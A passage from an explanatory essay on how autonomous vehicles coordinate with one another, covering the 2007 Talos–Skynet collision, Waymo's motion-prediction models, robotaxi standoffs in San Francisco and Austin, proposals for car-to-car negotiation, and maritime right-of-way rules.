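| 3 h 00 | Caroline, Talos | The two approached each other in an open area without lanes | Collision |
| 4 h 00 | Odin, Talos | Both stopped at an intersection, then both set off | Talos swerved and Odin went first |
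| 4 h 30 | Skynet, Talos | Talos was overtaking Skynet in an intersection when Skynet set off | Collision |
| 5 h 20 | Ben, Talos | Both stopped at an intersection, then both set off | Ben stopped again and Talos went first |

MIT's Talos appears in five of the seven incidents, but this does not show that it drove worst. Fletcher and colleagues compiled the list from the race webcast and vehicle logs, and they knew the MIT and Cornell logs best. The only incident without Talos or Cornell's Skynet was featured in the webcast. Close calls between other teams' robots may have gone unrecorded, so the list cannot give a rate of incidents per encounter.

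McBride and colleagues write that XAV-250 slowed down and took evasive action when it met Skynet in its lane, while the joint account of the incident mentions only that officials paused both vehicles.

Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007* reported that problem encounters dropped dramatically during the second mission, after five robots had left the race. Weaker robots were gone, but the remaining robots also had fewer chances to meet each other. Eleven cars can form 55 pairs and six cars only 15, so a large drop would be likely even if the remaining robots drove no better than before.

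### Two cars that both stopped and both went

Odin and Talos got out of their difficulty without help. Talos was waiting at a stop line to drive straight across an intersection. Odin was approaching on the crossing road and meant to turn left into the street that Talos was also heading for. Talos correctly gave way. Its software judged when the way was clear by estimating the time to contact, which is the other car's distance divided by its closing speed. Odin then stopped as it entered the intersection, so its closing speed fell to zero and the time to contact became infinite. Talos set off, and so did Odin.

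As in the doorway game from the first section, both cars yielded and then both went. The traffic code was supposed to settle which car went first, but the two programs had evidently applied it differently. Talos's software treated Odin as having lost its priority by stopping, while Odin's software presumably still treated Odin as next in line.

Odin then accelerated much faster than Talos and got ahead. Talos's software detected a moving object, projected the object's path toward the exit of the intersection, and found that Talos's planned route now crossed it. Talos braked and turned hard left. Odin and its chase car completed their turn, and Talos followed them down the street.

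Talos's encounter with Ben an hour and twenty minutes later began in the same way. Talos was waiting to turn left across Ben's path. Ben stopped, which made the time to contact infinite, and both cars moved. But Ben crept forward so slowly that Talos's software classified it as a stationary object, well to the right of the planned path, and Talos kept turning. This time Ben stopped and waited until the intersection was clear.

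### Why MIT stopped classifying vehicles

Talos's laser scanners measured the shapes around it fifteen times a second, and its software matched each cluster of points with the nearest cluster from the previous scan to estimate a velocity. The software classed clusters that moved fast enough as moving obstacles, but did not label anything as a car. It marked a no-go area ahead of each moving obstacle, with longer areas for faster obstacles. The area followed the lane or, in an intersection, extended toward the exit that best fitted the obstacle's direction of travel. The software treated everything else as a static obstacle, with a position and a size but no predicted motion.

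The dividing line was 3.0 m/s, about the speed of a slow jog. With a lower threshold, Talos would have braked for buildings, because stationary objects can appear to move. As Talos drove forward, more of a wall came into view, and the centre of the visible part shifted. If Talos could see only a small patch of a distant wall through a gap between nearer objects, the patch seemed to slide along as the car moved, like an approaching vehicle.

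MIT had first tried to classify cars by their approximate size, which produced many false alarms in cluttered streets. Until June 2007 the software still identified vehicles by their size and closeness to a lane. Then, during a test, sensor noise briefly interrupted its detection of a car waiting at an intersection. When the car reappeared, the software gave it a new identification number and treated it as a new arrival. Talos therefore drove off out of turn, although the order had not changed for the other driver. Order of arrival determines who goes first only if the software keeps identifying each waiting car as the same car.

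Fletcher and colleagues blame dependencies within the software. Programs that received the label "vehicle" relied on it completely and failed when it was wrong or briefly missing. Sorting objects by motion removed that dependence, worked much better in clutter, and on the whole coped with the more complex traffic of the final.

As a result, Talos could not represent a stationary car that was about to move. Its software treated such a car like a concrete barrier. Several other teams partly solved this problem with a "was moving" flag that stayed attached to any object they had once seen in motion. This works for a car that drives up and stops in full view, but not for one that is already stationary when the sensors first detect it, or one that has only ever moved very slowly.

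### How Skynet came to stop in the intersection

Skynet's software was more ambitious in some respects, giving each obstacle a lasting identification number and estimating whether it had stopped, whether it was shaped like a car and which lane it occupied. Its weak point was matching sensor readings to objects. Wrong matches occasionally produced a phantom obstacle, which appeared in the computer's map but did not exist on the road.

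Half an hour after Talos met Odin, Skynet reached the end of George Boulevard and began to turn onto the oval Main Circuit. Cornell's software drew its lanes as polygons by joining DARPA's GPS points with straight lines. On a sharp bend these polygons left out much of the real lane, and concrete barriers on the right filled much of what remained. Skynet would not normally plan a path outside the polygon, and the space left inside it was so narrow that small errors in the measured position of a barrier made the turn look impossible. Skynet kept tapping its brakes as a result.

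Then a phantom obstacle appeared partway into the lane, and Skynet made an emergency stop. The software deleted the phantom after about two seconds, but by then it had marked the lane as blocked and started a recovery routine, one of ten during the race. Skynet reversed toward the stop line, drove forward, found the turn impossible again and stopped. The routine then stopped confining Skynet's path to the lane, but the way ahead still looked blocked, and a rule against endless loops prevented it from reversing a second time. It started a timer and waited.

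Talos had been queuing behind Skynet's chase car. A bug in Talos's software had mapped its lane as three metres too wide on the left, so its planner found room to pass. Talos was level with the chase car when Skynet backed onto the point at the stop line that Talos was heading for, and Talos stopped. Skynet moved forward again and Talos drove up to the line. Nothing was coming from the left, so Talos pulled out.

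Talos's software usually kept a buffer zone in front of and behind obstacles in a lane, but not in intersections, where its designers expected stationary objects to be signposts, traffic islands and overhanging trees. Talos's planner plotted a path around the left of Skynet and then back to the right, into the lane beyond.

Just as Talos moved out to pass, a slight variation in the laser data made Skynet's path look clear, and Skynet drove forward at about 1.5 m/s. Two parts of its software could have stopped it, but the traffic monitor disregarded Talos because Talos was outside the lane polygon, and the path planner disregarded Talos because it was not yet in the way. Skynet had relaxed the lane boundaries for its own movements but still used them to decide which other cars were relevant.

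### The last second

With the moment of contact as time zero, the two logs fit together as follows.

| Time | Talos | Skynet |
|---|---|---|
| −1 s | Turning right across Skynet's front at about 2 m/s | Front lasers pick up Talos and tracking begins |
| −0.55 s | Planner finds that no safe path is left | Continues forward |
| −0.5 s | Replanning, no evasive manoeuvre yet | Talos is now too close to sense, so the software assumes it keeps its speed and heading |
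| −0.4 s | Coasting, and DARPA pauses it | Continues forward |
| 0 | Contact at 1.5 m/s | Contact, with no earlier change of speed or heading |
| +0.75 s | At rest, about 0.3 m from where its own course would have put it | Slows rapidly to a stop |

Skynet could not track Talos's motion until one second before contact. The laser scanners on Skynet's sides swept vertically, so they gave only a rough position and no speed. By the time Talos came into view of the front scanners, Skynet had barriers on its right and Talos on its left.

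Talos had slightly more scope to react. At 2 m/s a car covers 1.1 metres in 0.55 seconds, and firm braking at 6 m/s² would stop it in about a third of a metre. Replanning and the delay before the brakes acted took up much of the available time. The emergency plan also kept the steering of the last workable path, so Talos was turning toward Skynet as it slowed. Fletcher and colleagues suggest that in an emergency the planner should relax the lane boundary and prioritise avoiding the collision.

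There was space for either car to swing wide, and Main Circuit was one-way at that point, so neither would have met oncoming traffic. But DARPA's qualifying rounds had tested the robots on merging into heavy traffic beside concrete barriers, and the teams had tuned them to enter their lanes quickly. Fletcher and colleagues describe a funnelling effect, with both cars heading for the best line into the same lane. The two cars were built separately, but preparing for the same test had led them to behave in the same way. That would have helped them pass each other in a corridor, but here it sent them both towards the same space.

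### A bug and a missing prediction

Fletcher and colleagues name seven contributing factors in the two cars' software and count only one, the widened lane, as a plain bug. They see little to learn from that bug except that MIT should have tested more. The other six, such as the speed threshold and the phantom obstacles, came from hard trade-offs.

Without the lane bug, Talos would have stayed in the queue and this collision would not have happened. But the bug was not the main problem, because the same weakness had caused a collision with Caroline ninety minutes before the bug played any part. In that earlier collision, Talos was crossing an open area with no lanes to draw wrongly, and Caroline was driving slowly toward it. Talos's software kept registering Caroline as a static obstacle in a slightly different place, so Talos kept adjusting its path to squeeze between the obstacle and a fence,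 and braked too late.

Better sensors would fix only part of that weakness. A threshold of 1 m/s would have let Talos predict Skynet's motion once Skynet was moving. But Skynet was standing still when Talos committed to passing it, so even a perfect measurement of its speed could not have shown that it might set off. To anticipate that, the software would have needed to represent Skynet as something that can start moving by itself.

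Fletcher and colleagues observe that human drivers prefer never to cross directly in front of an occupied vehicle, even a stationary one. Earlier in the race, when Skynet was stopped in the wrong lane, the driver of Ben's chase car mounted the kerb to get round it, although Ben had just shown there was room to pass on the road.

### Assumptions that failed together

The joint account attributes the collision to "confounding assumptions". Talos's software assumed that anything slow inside an intersection would stay where it was, and Skynet's assumed that a car outside its lane would stay out of its way. Both assumptions hold for most traffic, since drivers seldom stop in a clear intersection for no reason or squeeze past a queue and cut in at the front. In this case, Skynet did the first and Talos did the second.

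Fletcher and colleagues infer this because both cars got through many similar situations and finished the race. That is weak evidence by itself, since a serious fault in one car could also stay hidden for hours if the situation that triggered it was rare. Talos's five recorded encounters are a better test.

| Encounter | Did Talos's software track the other robot as moving? | Did the other robot stop? | Result |
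|---|---|---|---|
| Caroline, turning | Yes | No | Talos braked hard |
| Caroline, open area | No | No | Collision |
| Odin | Yes | No | Talos swerved |
| Skynet | No | No | Collision |
| Ben | No | Yes | No contact |

The two collisions were the only cases in which neither robot responded in time. In reciprocal-avoidance terms, their shares of the correction added up to roughly zero. Five cases are weak evidence, but they support part of the diagnosis, because contact occurred only when both robots failed. They also suggest that "confounding" overemphasises the particular pairing. Talos had the same blind spot with three different robots, and only some of them compensated for it.

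Talos drove among the human-driven cars largely without incident, and its troubles came in slow encounters with other robots. The human drivers probably often made up for its faults by keeping clear when they saw a strange car coming. A team that tests its robot only among careful human drivers can therefore miss a fault that appears when it meets another robot.

The two robots' failures were also correlated, because driving slowly at close quarters made each car more likely to overlook the other. Talos's software ignored slow objects, and Skynet's sensors could not track a car right beside it. If each overlooked the other in one close encounter out of ten, both would do so in more than the one out of a hundred expected from independent failures.

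MIT's team had considered building a simulator in which copies of Talos would meet each other, but gave up the idea for lack of time. Such self-play might well have exposed the problem with slow cars, because each copy would have had just as much trouble tracking the other as it edged through an intersection. Reproducing Cornell's phantom obstacles or lane polygons would have required cross-play, with Cornell's software driving the other car.

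### Sending intentions

DARPA's traffic drivers found it unnerving that they could not make eye contact with the robots, and began watching the robots' front wheels to guess where they would go. Fletcher and colleagues propose that driverless cars should transmit their plans to nearby vehicles, which they think could work better than eye contact between people. A car would start with very conservative assumptions about all other traffic and relax them for any vehicle that had transmitted its plan.

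Driverless cars could exchange messages to avoid collisions, but many vehicles would lack the equipment for a long time, and those that had it might send inaccurate data. In military use, other parties may not cooperate, and an enemy could block the signals. Whether rival companies' cars should exchange such messages is still debated.

The Victorville logs also suggest that a car's intention can change too quickly for a message about it to be useful. While Talos was moving up to pass, Skynet's software regarded the way ahead as blocked. An accurate message would have said that Skynet was waiting, which would have made the pass look safer. A small fluctuation in laser data then changed Skynet's plan. A second message would have helped only if it had reached Talos appreciably before its planner ran out of safe paths, 0.55 seconds before contact.

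A message from Talos to Skynet looks more promising than one from Skynet to Talos. Before Skynet moved, Talos had already planned to go around it and cut back in. If Skynet had received that path, it would have had a reason to stay put, and its blind side would have mattered much less. But this would have worked only if Skynet's software acted on the path of a car outside its lane and both cars located that path in the same place. An error of 1.5 metres, like the one between XAV-250 and Talos, could have made a car that was cutting in appear safely beyond Skynet's front bumper.

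### Whether it would have helped to know that the other car was a robot

Talos's software did not identify Skynet as an active vehicle. A car that might start moving at any moment needs a clear space in front of it, whether a person or a computer is driving. If Talos's software had kept that space clear, its planner would have had to wait or go much wider, and it would not have needed to recognise Skynet as a machine to do so.

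Even recognising another car as a car was difficult in 2007. Fletcher and colleagues later ran a vehicle detector on the data that Talos had recorded. It found Skynet and the chase car in only a fraction of the images, and it also wrongly reported vehicles among the trees. They think the detector might have let Talos keep a buffer around Skynet, but add that even a perfect detector would give only a car's current course, so stop-and-start driving requires wide margins or some other source of information.

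Skynet's case shows that identifying other cars does little on its own to prevent collisions. Its software estimated whether objects were shaped like cars and kept a list of other road users to monitor. The car still hit Talos because the rule for deciding which cars were relevant excluded anything outside the polygon.

Recognising other cars as robots might still have helped. In 2007, robots stopped for things that were not there far more often than people do. XAV-250 went out of the race because it mistook a rain gutter or the crown of the road for a kerb and waited too long at a stop sign. A human driver who stops in an empty intersection on a clear day has probably broken down or is letting someone pass, but a robot may have stopped for a false obstacle and may start again as soon as that obstacle disappears from its map. A program that accounted for this could have assigned a higher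 probability to Skynet's sudden start.

According to Fletcher and colleagues, the driver of Ben's chase car took to the kerb to allow for what Skynet might do. The driver gave Skynet more room than an ordinary car would need, apparently because its next move was unpredictable. Software could give every active vehicle that much room without recognising robots, but it would then lose time behind every parked car with its engine running. To predict when Skynet would reverse or set off, Talos would have needed to know how Cornell's recovery routine worked, not just that Skynet was a robot.

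## Robotaxis and delivery robots of rival companies on public streets

Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, now meet rival companies' cars on ordinary streets, where no official can pause them as in a race. These meetings are probably becoming much more common. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, added 771 in six months. The number of possible Waymo–Tesla pairs in the state therefore grew more than 35-fold, although many of these cars are in different cities and some may not be in service yet.

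### How Waymo's software predicts other traffic

Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one part of the software combines these readings into a list of objects and their attributes. It also produces embeddings, which are strings of numbers in which a neural network summarises useful information. A vision-language model interprets rare scenes, such as a vehicle on fire beside a lane that is physically clear. A decoder uses these outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose paths for the car. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate program then checks each path and blocks any that breaks a traffic law or risks a collision.

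*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the prediction step developed by Waymo researchers. They trained models that use five seconds of history to predict the next eleven seconds for eight agents together. An agent can be the Waymo itself, another vehicle, a pedestrian or a cyclist. The models receive each agent's position, heading, velocity and size, along with the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights.

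The model divides the future into short steps. At each step it picks a small movement for every agent from a fixed list, much as a language model picks the next word. If S is the scene and a(m, t) is the movement of agent m at step t, the probability of one joint future is

p = ∏ₜ ∏ₘ p( a(m, t) | all agents' earlier movements, S ).

In the model, agents move independently within a single step, but each movement depends on what all of them did in earlier steps. Suppose two cars face each other at a narrow gap, and the model gives each a 30% chance of setting off in the first step. Both then set off in 9% of the predicted futures. In most of those futures, at least one car should brake soon afterwards, because drivers in the training data did so. These predictions include reactions, whereas the velocity obstacle assumes that the other party will hold its course.

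Baniodeh and colleagues trained their model on 5.6 million miles driven by human safety drivers in Waymo vehicles, and excluded all autonomous driving. Some of the surrounding vehicles in San Francisco or Phoenix may have been robotaxis, but people presumably drove most of them. The model therefore represents another car as a typical road user, and would predict that a rival robotaxi will react roughly as a person would. Waymo says it also trains its deployed software on its autonomous driving, which now far exceeds its human-driven data in mileage.

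Waymo also trains its software in simulations where the surrounding traffic responds when its car brakes or swerves. Engineers can set how the other road users behave (Waymo, 2026). The Decoder reports that Waymo built a leaner version for longer scenes, such as negotiating passage in a narrow lane. Waymo can therefore simulate its car meeting another Waymo or an imitation of a rival's car, but it would need the rival's help to test against the rival's actual software.

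### Whether a Waymo recognises a rival robotaxi

None of the model inputs listed by Baniodeh and colleagues identifies a car as autonomous. The model would represent a robotaxi from Amazon-owned Zoox as a box with a size, a heading and a speed. Waymo's broader descriptions of its system do not mention identifying rival robotaxis either.

The deployed software might still recognise other robotaxis without an explicit label. Cameras can capture the sensors on a robotaxi's roof, and a network with enough examples could learn that cars with them tend to wait longer. The embeddings could encode that pattern even if no engineer had designed them to. This would count as recognition if it changed the prediction, but Waymo's published descriptions do not show whether it happens.

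Baniodeh and colleagues also found that a model can learn about driving from other traffic. They trained models only on the vehicles and people around the Waymo, then had them predict the Waymo's own movements. The models did reasonably well, and ten observed miles were as useful for training as two or three miles of demonstrated driving. If several companies train this way on today's streets, each fleet may learn some of the others' habits. Robotaxis could then develop a shared convention even if none of them recognised the others as machines.

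### A delivery robot at a crossing in West Hollywood

On the evening of 27 December 2024, a Waymo turning right in West Hollywood, California, hit a pavement delivery robot made by Serve Robotics. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) describes a video of the collision. The robot crosses the street, reaches the kerb, backs up a little to correct its position and is moving toward the ramp when the Waymo hits it. Waymo told TechCrunch that its car had braked hard and was travelling at 4 mph when it made contact.

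Waymo also reported what is evidently the same crash to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), although the public version of the report doesn't give the exact day. According to the text in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the Waymo had a green light and the robot was crossing against a steady red hand signal. The robot stopped in the leftmost lane of the street the Waymo was entering. The Waymo began to turn into the rightmost lane, and the robot set off again into its path.

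The accounts disagree on some details. Waymo's spokesperson told TechCrunch that the robot had paused at the kerb, not in the leftmost lane. TechCrunch wrote that neither machine was damaged, while Waymo reported damage to both. TechCrunch could not tell from the video whether the robot had crossed against the signal.

Waymo's spokesperson said the software had correctly identified the robot as an inanimate object, and that the car drives more cautiously around pedestrians. The label is accurate but of little use for predicting movement, because it also covers objects that never move by themselves, such as traffic cones. If a pedestrian had stopped halfway across the same street, the Waymo would probably have left more room. Waymo did not tell TechCrunch what movement its software had predicted, so it is unclear whether the label contributed to the collision. In the 2007 collision, too, a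 stationary machine started moving just as another was passing in front of it.

Serve confirmed that a remote supervisor was controlling the robot, which was still its normal practice at intersections, so the incident was not a clean test of two autonomous machines. The supervisor may have made the decision to move off again. If so, the Waymo would have needed to predict what a person driving a small vehicle through a camera would do, and identifying the vehicle as a robot could have led to a wrong prediction.

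Afterwards, the two companies confirmed that they had been in touch about avoiding similar incidents. Two companies can coordinate directly, but coordinating every maker of robotaxis and delivery robots in a city would require something closer to a standard.

### Two Waymos in a dead end

Vehicles running the same software can still fail to coordinate. On 6 December 2025, two empty Waymos touched while turning round in a dead-end street in San Francisco. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that a third Waymo, coming the other way, appeared to stop when it sensed them. Residents could not get out. Waymo told KTVU that the cars had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn (*Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*). *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (Zhou,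 2025) quotes a fuller statement, in which Waymo added that its roadside team had driven the vehicles back to the depot manually.

The video shows only the aftermath of the coordination failure, which happened off camera when two cars running the same software moved into the same space. InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!* explains that a Waymo that detects an abnormal force brings itself to a controlled stop while remote staff review its sensor data. The two cars probably stood still because they had touched, and the third because they were in its way, although the video is easy to misread as three cars each waiting for another to go first.

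Waymo has not published a cause for the contact. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* reports that both cars were making multi-point turns. A car making such a turn changes direction repeatedly, so its current velocity is a poor guide to where it will be five seconds later. In a confined space, one car also has to wait while the other moves, and two cars running the same software may both make the same choice. Waymo operates both cars and could have them exchange plans, but whatever arrangement it had that day did not prevent the contact.

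A sensible rule can cause problems when every car follows it. Waymo had programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close to them. In 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Driverless Electric Cars Spotted Pulling Out of Parking Spaces*, the cars honked at each other in a San Francisco car park from as early as four in the morning. Waymo had not expected the feature to trigger so often in its own car parks, and reduced the noise with a software update.

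Two Waymos can also drive near each other without colliding. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes two of them changing lanes at the same moment in a two-lane tunnel. *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* (Miami New Times) reports on a 21-second clip of two Waymos facing each other at an intersection until one turns right.

A company can fix such problems between its own cars fairly easily, because its engineers can change the software in all of them at once. If the two cars belong to different companies, each company can change only its own car's software.

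### Three companies' cars on a narrow street in Austin

In late October 2026, a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, blocked each other on a street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars along both sides. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) describes a video of the incident as the first of a three-way standoff between robotaxis. 610 KONA's *3 Austin Texas Cybercabs “Fight” for Position on Busy Street* dates the standoff to 25 October, when a Formula 1 race had brought extra traffic to the city.

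News reports disagree on what the cars did. World Journal's *誰會讓路？* ("Who will give way?") describes the footage in the most detail. iFeng's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) attributes its version to the person who filmed the cars.

| Account | Cybercab | Waymo | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Journal | Stuck behind parked cars | Took the middle of the road and kept closing in on the Zoox | Reversed until a parked car behind blocked it |
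| iFeng | Tried to reverse, then moved back and forth | Kept inching forward | Met the Waymo head-on |
| 610 KONA | Stationary | Went round the Cybercab, then reportedly advanced toward the Zoox | Blocked the Waymo's path |

In all three accounts, the Waymo moves forward. The Cybercab stands still in two of them, so the Zoox is more likely to have reversed, but the evidence is thin. According to World Journal, the video ends before the cars get free. None of these reports includes a statement from Waymo, Zoox or Tesla.

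iFeng's article describes one of the cars reversing, although the second half of its headline means that none of them would give way. In World Journal's version, the Waymo went and the Zoox yielded, but the Zoox then ran out of room. World Journal adds that the Waymo already had enough space to pass but stayed close to the Zoox instead of steering into the gap.

Commenters online suggested that the Waymo's software had misidentified the Zoox's front as its rear. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because the Zoox looks much the same at both ends and can drive in either direction. When it reverses away from another car, it moves exactly as it would if it were driving forward ahead of that car. Software that inferred the Zoox's heading from its motion would treat it as a car to follow, close up behind it and wait for it to continue. If that is what happened, identifying the vehicle's model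 would have helped, but identifying only that a computer was driving it would not have been enough. Without the logs, it is equally possible that the Waymo's software classed the gap as too narrow or was following advice from remote staff.

A Tesla robotaxi and a Waymo had a similar encounter in Austin earlier, in July 2025. They met at a narrow opening, and the Tesla gave way after five minutes, according to Thompson (2025) in *Tesla Robotaxi and Waymo come head-to-head in Texas, see how they react*. Viewers suspected that a remote operator had stepped in. A safety monitor in the car may also have helped, since Tesla did not begin offering rides without one until January 2026.

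In early November 2026, a passenger in a Cybercab photographed a Waymo stopped nose to nose with it. According to the passenger's account in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026), the Waymo had turned into the wrong lane as a second Waymo came up behind the Cybercab. The Cybercab could not back up until the Waymo behind it did. Yielding alone would not have cleared the road, because the cars also had to move in the right order.

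### How rarely anyone counts these meetings

A handful of viral videos doesn't indicate the failure rate when rival robotaxis meet, because people rarely film the meetings that pass without incident. iFeng puts Waymo's Austin fleet at about 250 cars. If each car met just one rival robotaxi a day, there would be more than 90,000 meetings a year, though the true number could be much higher or lower.

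In October 2026, Tesla released clips of its robotaxis in difficult situations. Infobae's *Cybercab vs. Waymo, el robotaxi de Elon Musk frena a tiempo* (2026) describes one in which a Tesla stops in its lane while a Waymo swings too wide on a right turn and partly enters that lane. In another, filmed at night, a Tesla brakes for an Avride car that pulls out too close to its path. The clips show that one car can make up for another's error by braking, but because Tesla chose which clips to release, they do not show how often this works.

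Official crash data are more complete, but they do not answer the question either. Under the federal reporting order, NHTSA counts an event as a crash only if physical contact by a vehicle causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury, so a standoff without contact does not count, however long it lasts. Zhou found more than 1,400 Waymo crashes in the federal data up to November 2025, with no indication of which involved another automated vehicle. In the Serve case, Waymo's form lists the other party as "Other, see Narrative". A researcher counting collisions between two machines would have to read each report's written description, and Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA safety records* lists 2,686 reports from eleven manufacturers.

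Serious collisions between rival robotaxis seem to be rare. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and either injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The article does not identify any of the other vehicles as a rival robotaxi, but rivals made up a tiny share of traffic at the time, so this is weak evidence that encounters between them and Waymos are safe.

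### Why careful cars get stuck

Two robotaxis at a narrow gap face the same tradeoff as the robots at the doorway, where more caution means fewer collisions but more deadlocks. Waymo's record is consistent with this. Understanding AI found that the mistakes Waymo's vehicles made were nearly always due to excessive caution, such as stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

When two cars are waiting for each other, a greater readiness to set off shortens the wait but makes it more likely that both move at once. Suppose the cars face each other, and every five seconds each decides independently whether to set off. If each does so with a probability of 2%, it takes about 25 rounds on average, or two minutes, before either car moves, and both move at once in only 1% of cases. If the probability is 20%, the wait falls to 14 seconds, but both move at once in 11% of cases. They may still avoid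 a collision, because each car can brake when it sees the other moving.

Human drivers usually break such ties quickly. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, told Zhou that they use eye contact and body language, while automated cars follow rigid rules and may hesitate when several of them meet. When a robotaxi meets a human driver, the person will probably resolve the tie by waving, reversing or just going, but when two robotaxis meet, there is no human driver to do this.

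Companies can also program their cars to hesitate less. According to Bindley, Waymo's cars have become noticeably more assertive and now pull away the moment a light turns green. This shortens the wait when the other car hesitates, but if every company did the same, both cars would more often move at the same time. Assertiveness cannot replace a rule for who goes first, and the Austin video may show a Waymo pressing forward against a car that had nowhere left to go.

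### How remote staff end a standoff

When a Waymo gets stuck, its software can request help from a remote specialist. According to InsideEVs, the specialist cannot steer the car but can suggest a way out, and the car then tries to plan a route along it. If that fails, Waymo may send a team to drive the car away. When two cars block each other and their software has no way to settle which one yields, a specialist can resolve it by suggesting that one of them reverse.

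The car does not always follow the advice. Attack of the Fanboy's *Waymo car gets stuck while trying to leave a parking lot* relates a rider's account of a Waymo that stopped sideways across a road in Atlanta. An agent speaking through the car said the vehicle was "not taking my suggestion" and brought in another specialist. People on the spot sometimes solve the problem faster. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* reports that when a Waymo blocked an ambulance after a shooting in Austin, a police officer appeared to speak to the company through the car's external speaker and then drove the car away.

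Remote help also becomes scarce when many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, 1,593 Waymos stalled for at least two minutes, and people had to move 64 of them physically, according to Hoodline (2026). The city's emergency department called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times that afternoon and was repeatedly put on hold.

Rival companies' cars have separate support staff. Unless the two teams can talk to each other, they face the same problem as the cars. Both teams may tell their cars to back up, then both see a clear road and tell them to go. People will probably sort this out sooner than two programs would, because they can see what the other car does and change their minds. But a company that relies on remote staff for these cases still needs a rule about who goes first.

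### The case for letting the cars negotiate

iFeng describes the Austin standoff as a structural problem. Each company's car relies on its own sensors and algorithms, and none can negotiate right of way with another brand. A radio channel for this purpose would let one car propose "I will reverse ten metres, then you pass" and the other accept. In the November case, the Cybercab could have asked the Waymo behind it to back up first.

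In the 2007 collision, Skynet's plan changed too late for a message to have helped. A standoff lasts for minutes, so the cars would have time to exchange messages. Even vision-language models, which Waymo says are too slow to control a car in real time, would have time to work out a sequence of moves while the cars stood still. A reply could also identify the other car as automated, which would make recognition easy.

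The most obvious objection to relying on radio is that not every vehicle will carry it. If a tenth of vehicles have radios, only one meeting in a hundred is between two equipped vehicles, and if half have them, one in four. This is a strong objection for ordinary traffic but a much weaker one for robotaxis, because a few companies control nearly all of them. Three companies could have equipped both cars in every pair in the Austin video.

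False messages are harder to deal with. Neither robot in the corridor game gains by lying about which side it will take, but at a narrow gap each car does better by going first, so a company could have its cars exaggerate their urgency. A digital signature shows who sent a message but doesn't show whether the message is true. One remedy is to ignore urgency and let a random draw or a fixed rule decide which car reverses. Each car should also keep checking with its own sensors that the other is doing what it agreed to, so that a false message could waste time but could not by itself cause a collision.

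Human drivers cannot take part in such a negotiation. If a human driver is waiting behind the Zoox, the Zoox cannot reverse as agreed with the Waymo until that driver moves. The cars would still need signals that everyone can see. Baniodeh and colleagues compare traffic to a constant dialogue of actions and reactions, and a car that starts to reverse shows everyone behind and in front what it is doing. But movement is an ambiguous signal, as the Zoox's retreat may have been for the Waymo.

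The case for a communication channel between robotaxis is therefore strongest when they have already stopped and no one else is in the way. In fast encounters and mixed traffic, each car still needs to be safe without one.

### Where the rules stand in 2026

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed in 2017 to require new cars to broadcast basic information such as their position, speed and heading, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023. Such messages would have done little for the cars in Austin, which could already measure these things at close range with their sensors but had no way to agree on the next move. SAE International, which writes technical standards for vehicles, has published a protocol for sharing and coordinating manoeuvres, J3186, but companies don't have to use it.

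In July 2026, NHTSA said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, according to Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026). The article, an opinion piece, argues that these standards should cover exceptional situations as well as ordinary driving, and define what remote helpers may authorise. It also points out that crash statistics miss problems such as blocked lanes.

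Texas now requires companies to register their automated vehicles with the state and prepare emergency plans with local police, according to Texas Public Radio. Neither requirement determines which robotaxi should reverse when two block each other.

A traffic law can settle which of two vehicles yields without any radio contact between them. In California, when two vehicles meet on a hill where the road is too narrow to pass, the one going down must yield and reverse if necessary. Human drivers can follow this rule, and a robotaxi can easily measure a slope. The rule does not apply on level streets.

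## Ships and the right-of-way rules at sea

The 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) cover nearly all meetings between ships at sea. They assign roles to two meeting ships based mainly on their positions and headings, which breaks the symmetry between them. The rules apply to every kind of watercraft and do not mention who is steering. A ship therefore has the same duties toward crewed and uncrewed vessels, and can follow the rules without recognising which kind it has met.

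### How the rules assign roles

NOAA's *U.S. Coast Pilot 8, Navigation Rules* (2026) contains the current text of the right-of-way rules. Five of them matter most when two ships under engine power can see each other and risk colliding.

| Rule | Subject | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Overtaking | A ship coming up from more than 22.5° behind the other's beam keeps clear |
| 14 | Head-on | Both ships turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side |
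| 15 | Crossing | The ship with the other on its starboard side keeps clear and, if possible, does not cross ahead |
| 16 | Give-way ship | Takes "early and substantial action" |
| 17 | Stand-on ship | Holds its course and speed, but may act if the other ship does not, and must act once the other can no longer prevent a collision alone |

The beam is the direction at right angles to the ship's length, so the overtaking sector runs from 112.5° to 247.5°, measured clockwise from the bow. Ships' lights mark the same boundaries. A green light on the starboard side and a red one on the port side each shine from dead ahead to 22.5° behind the beam, and a white sternlight covers the rest. If only the sternlight is visible from another ship at night, that ship is in the overtaking sector.

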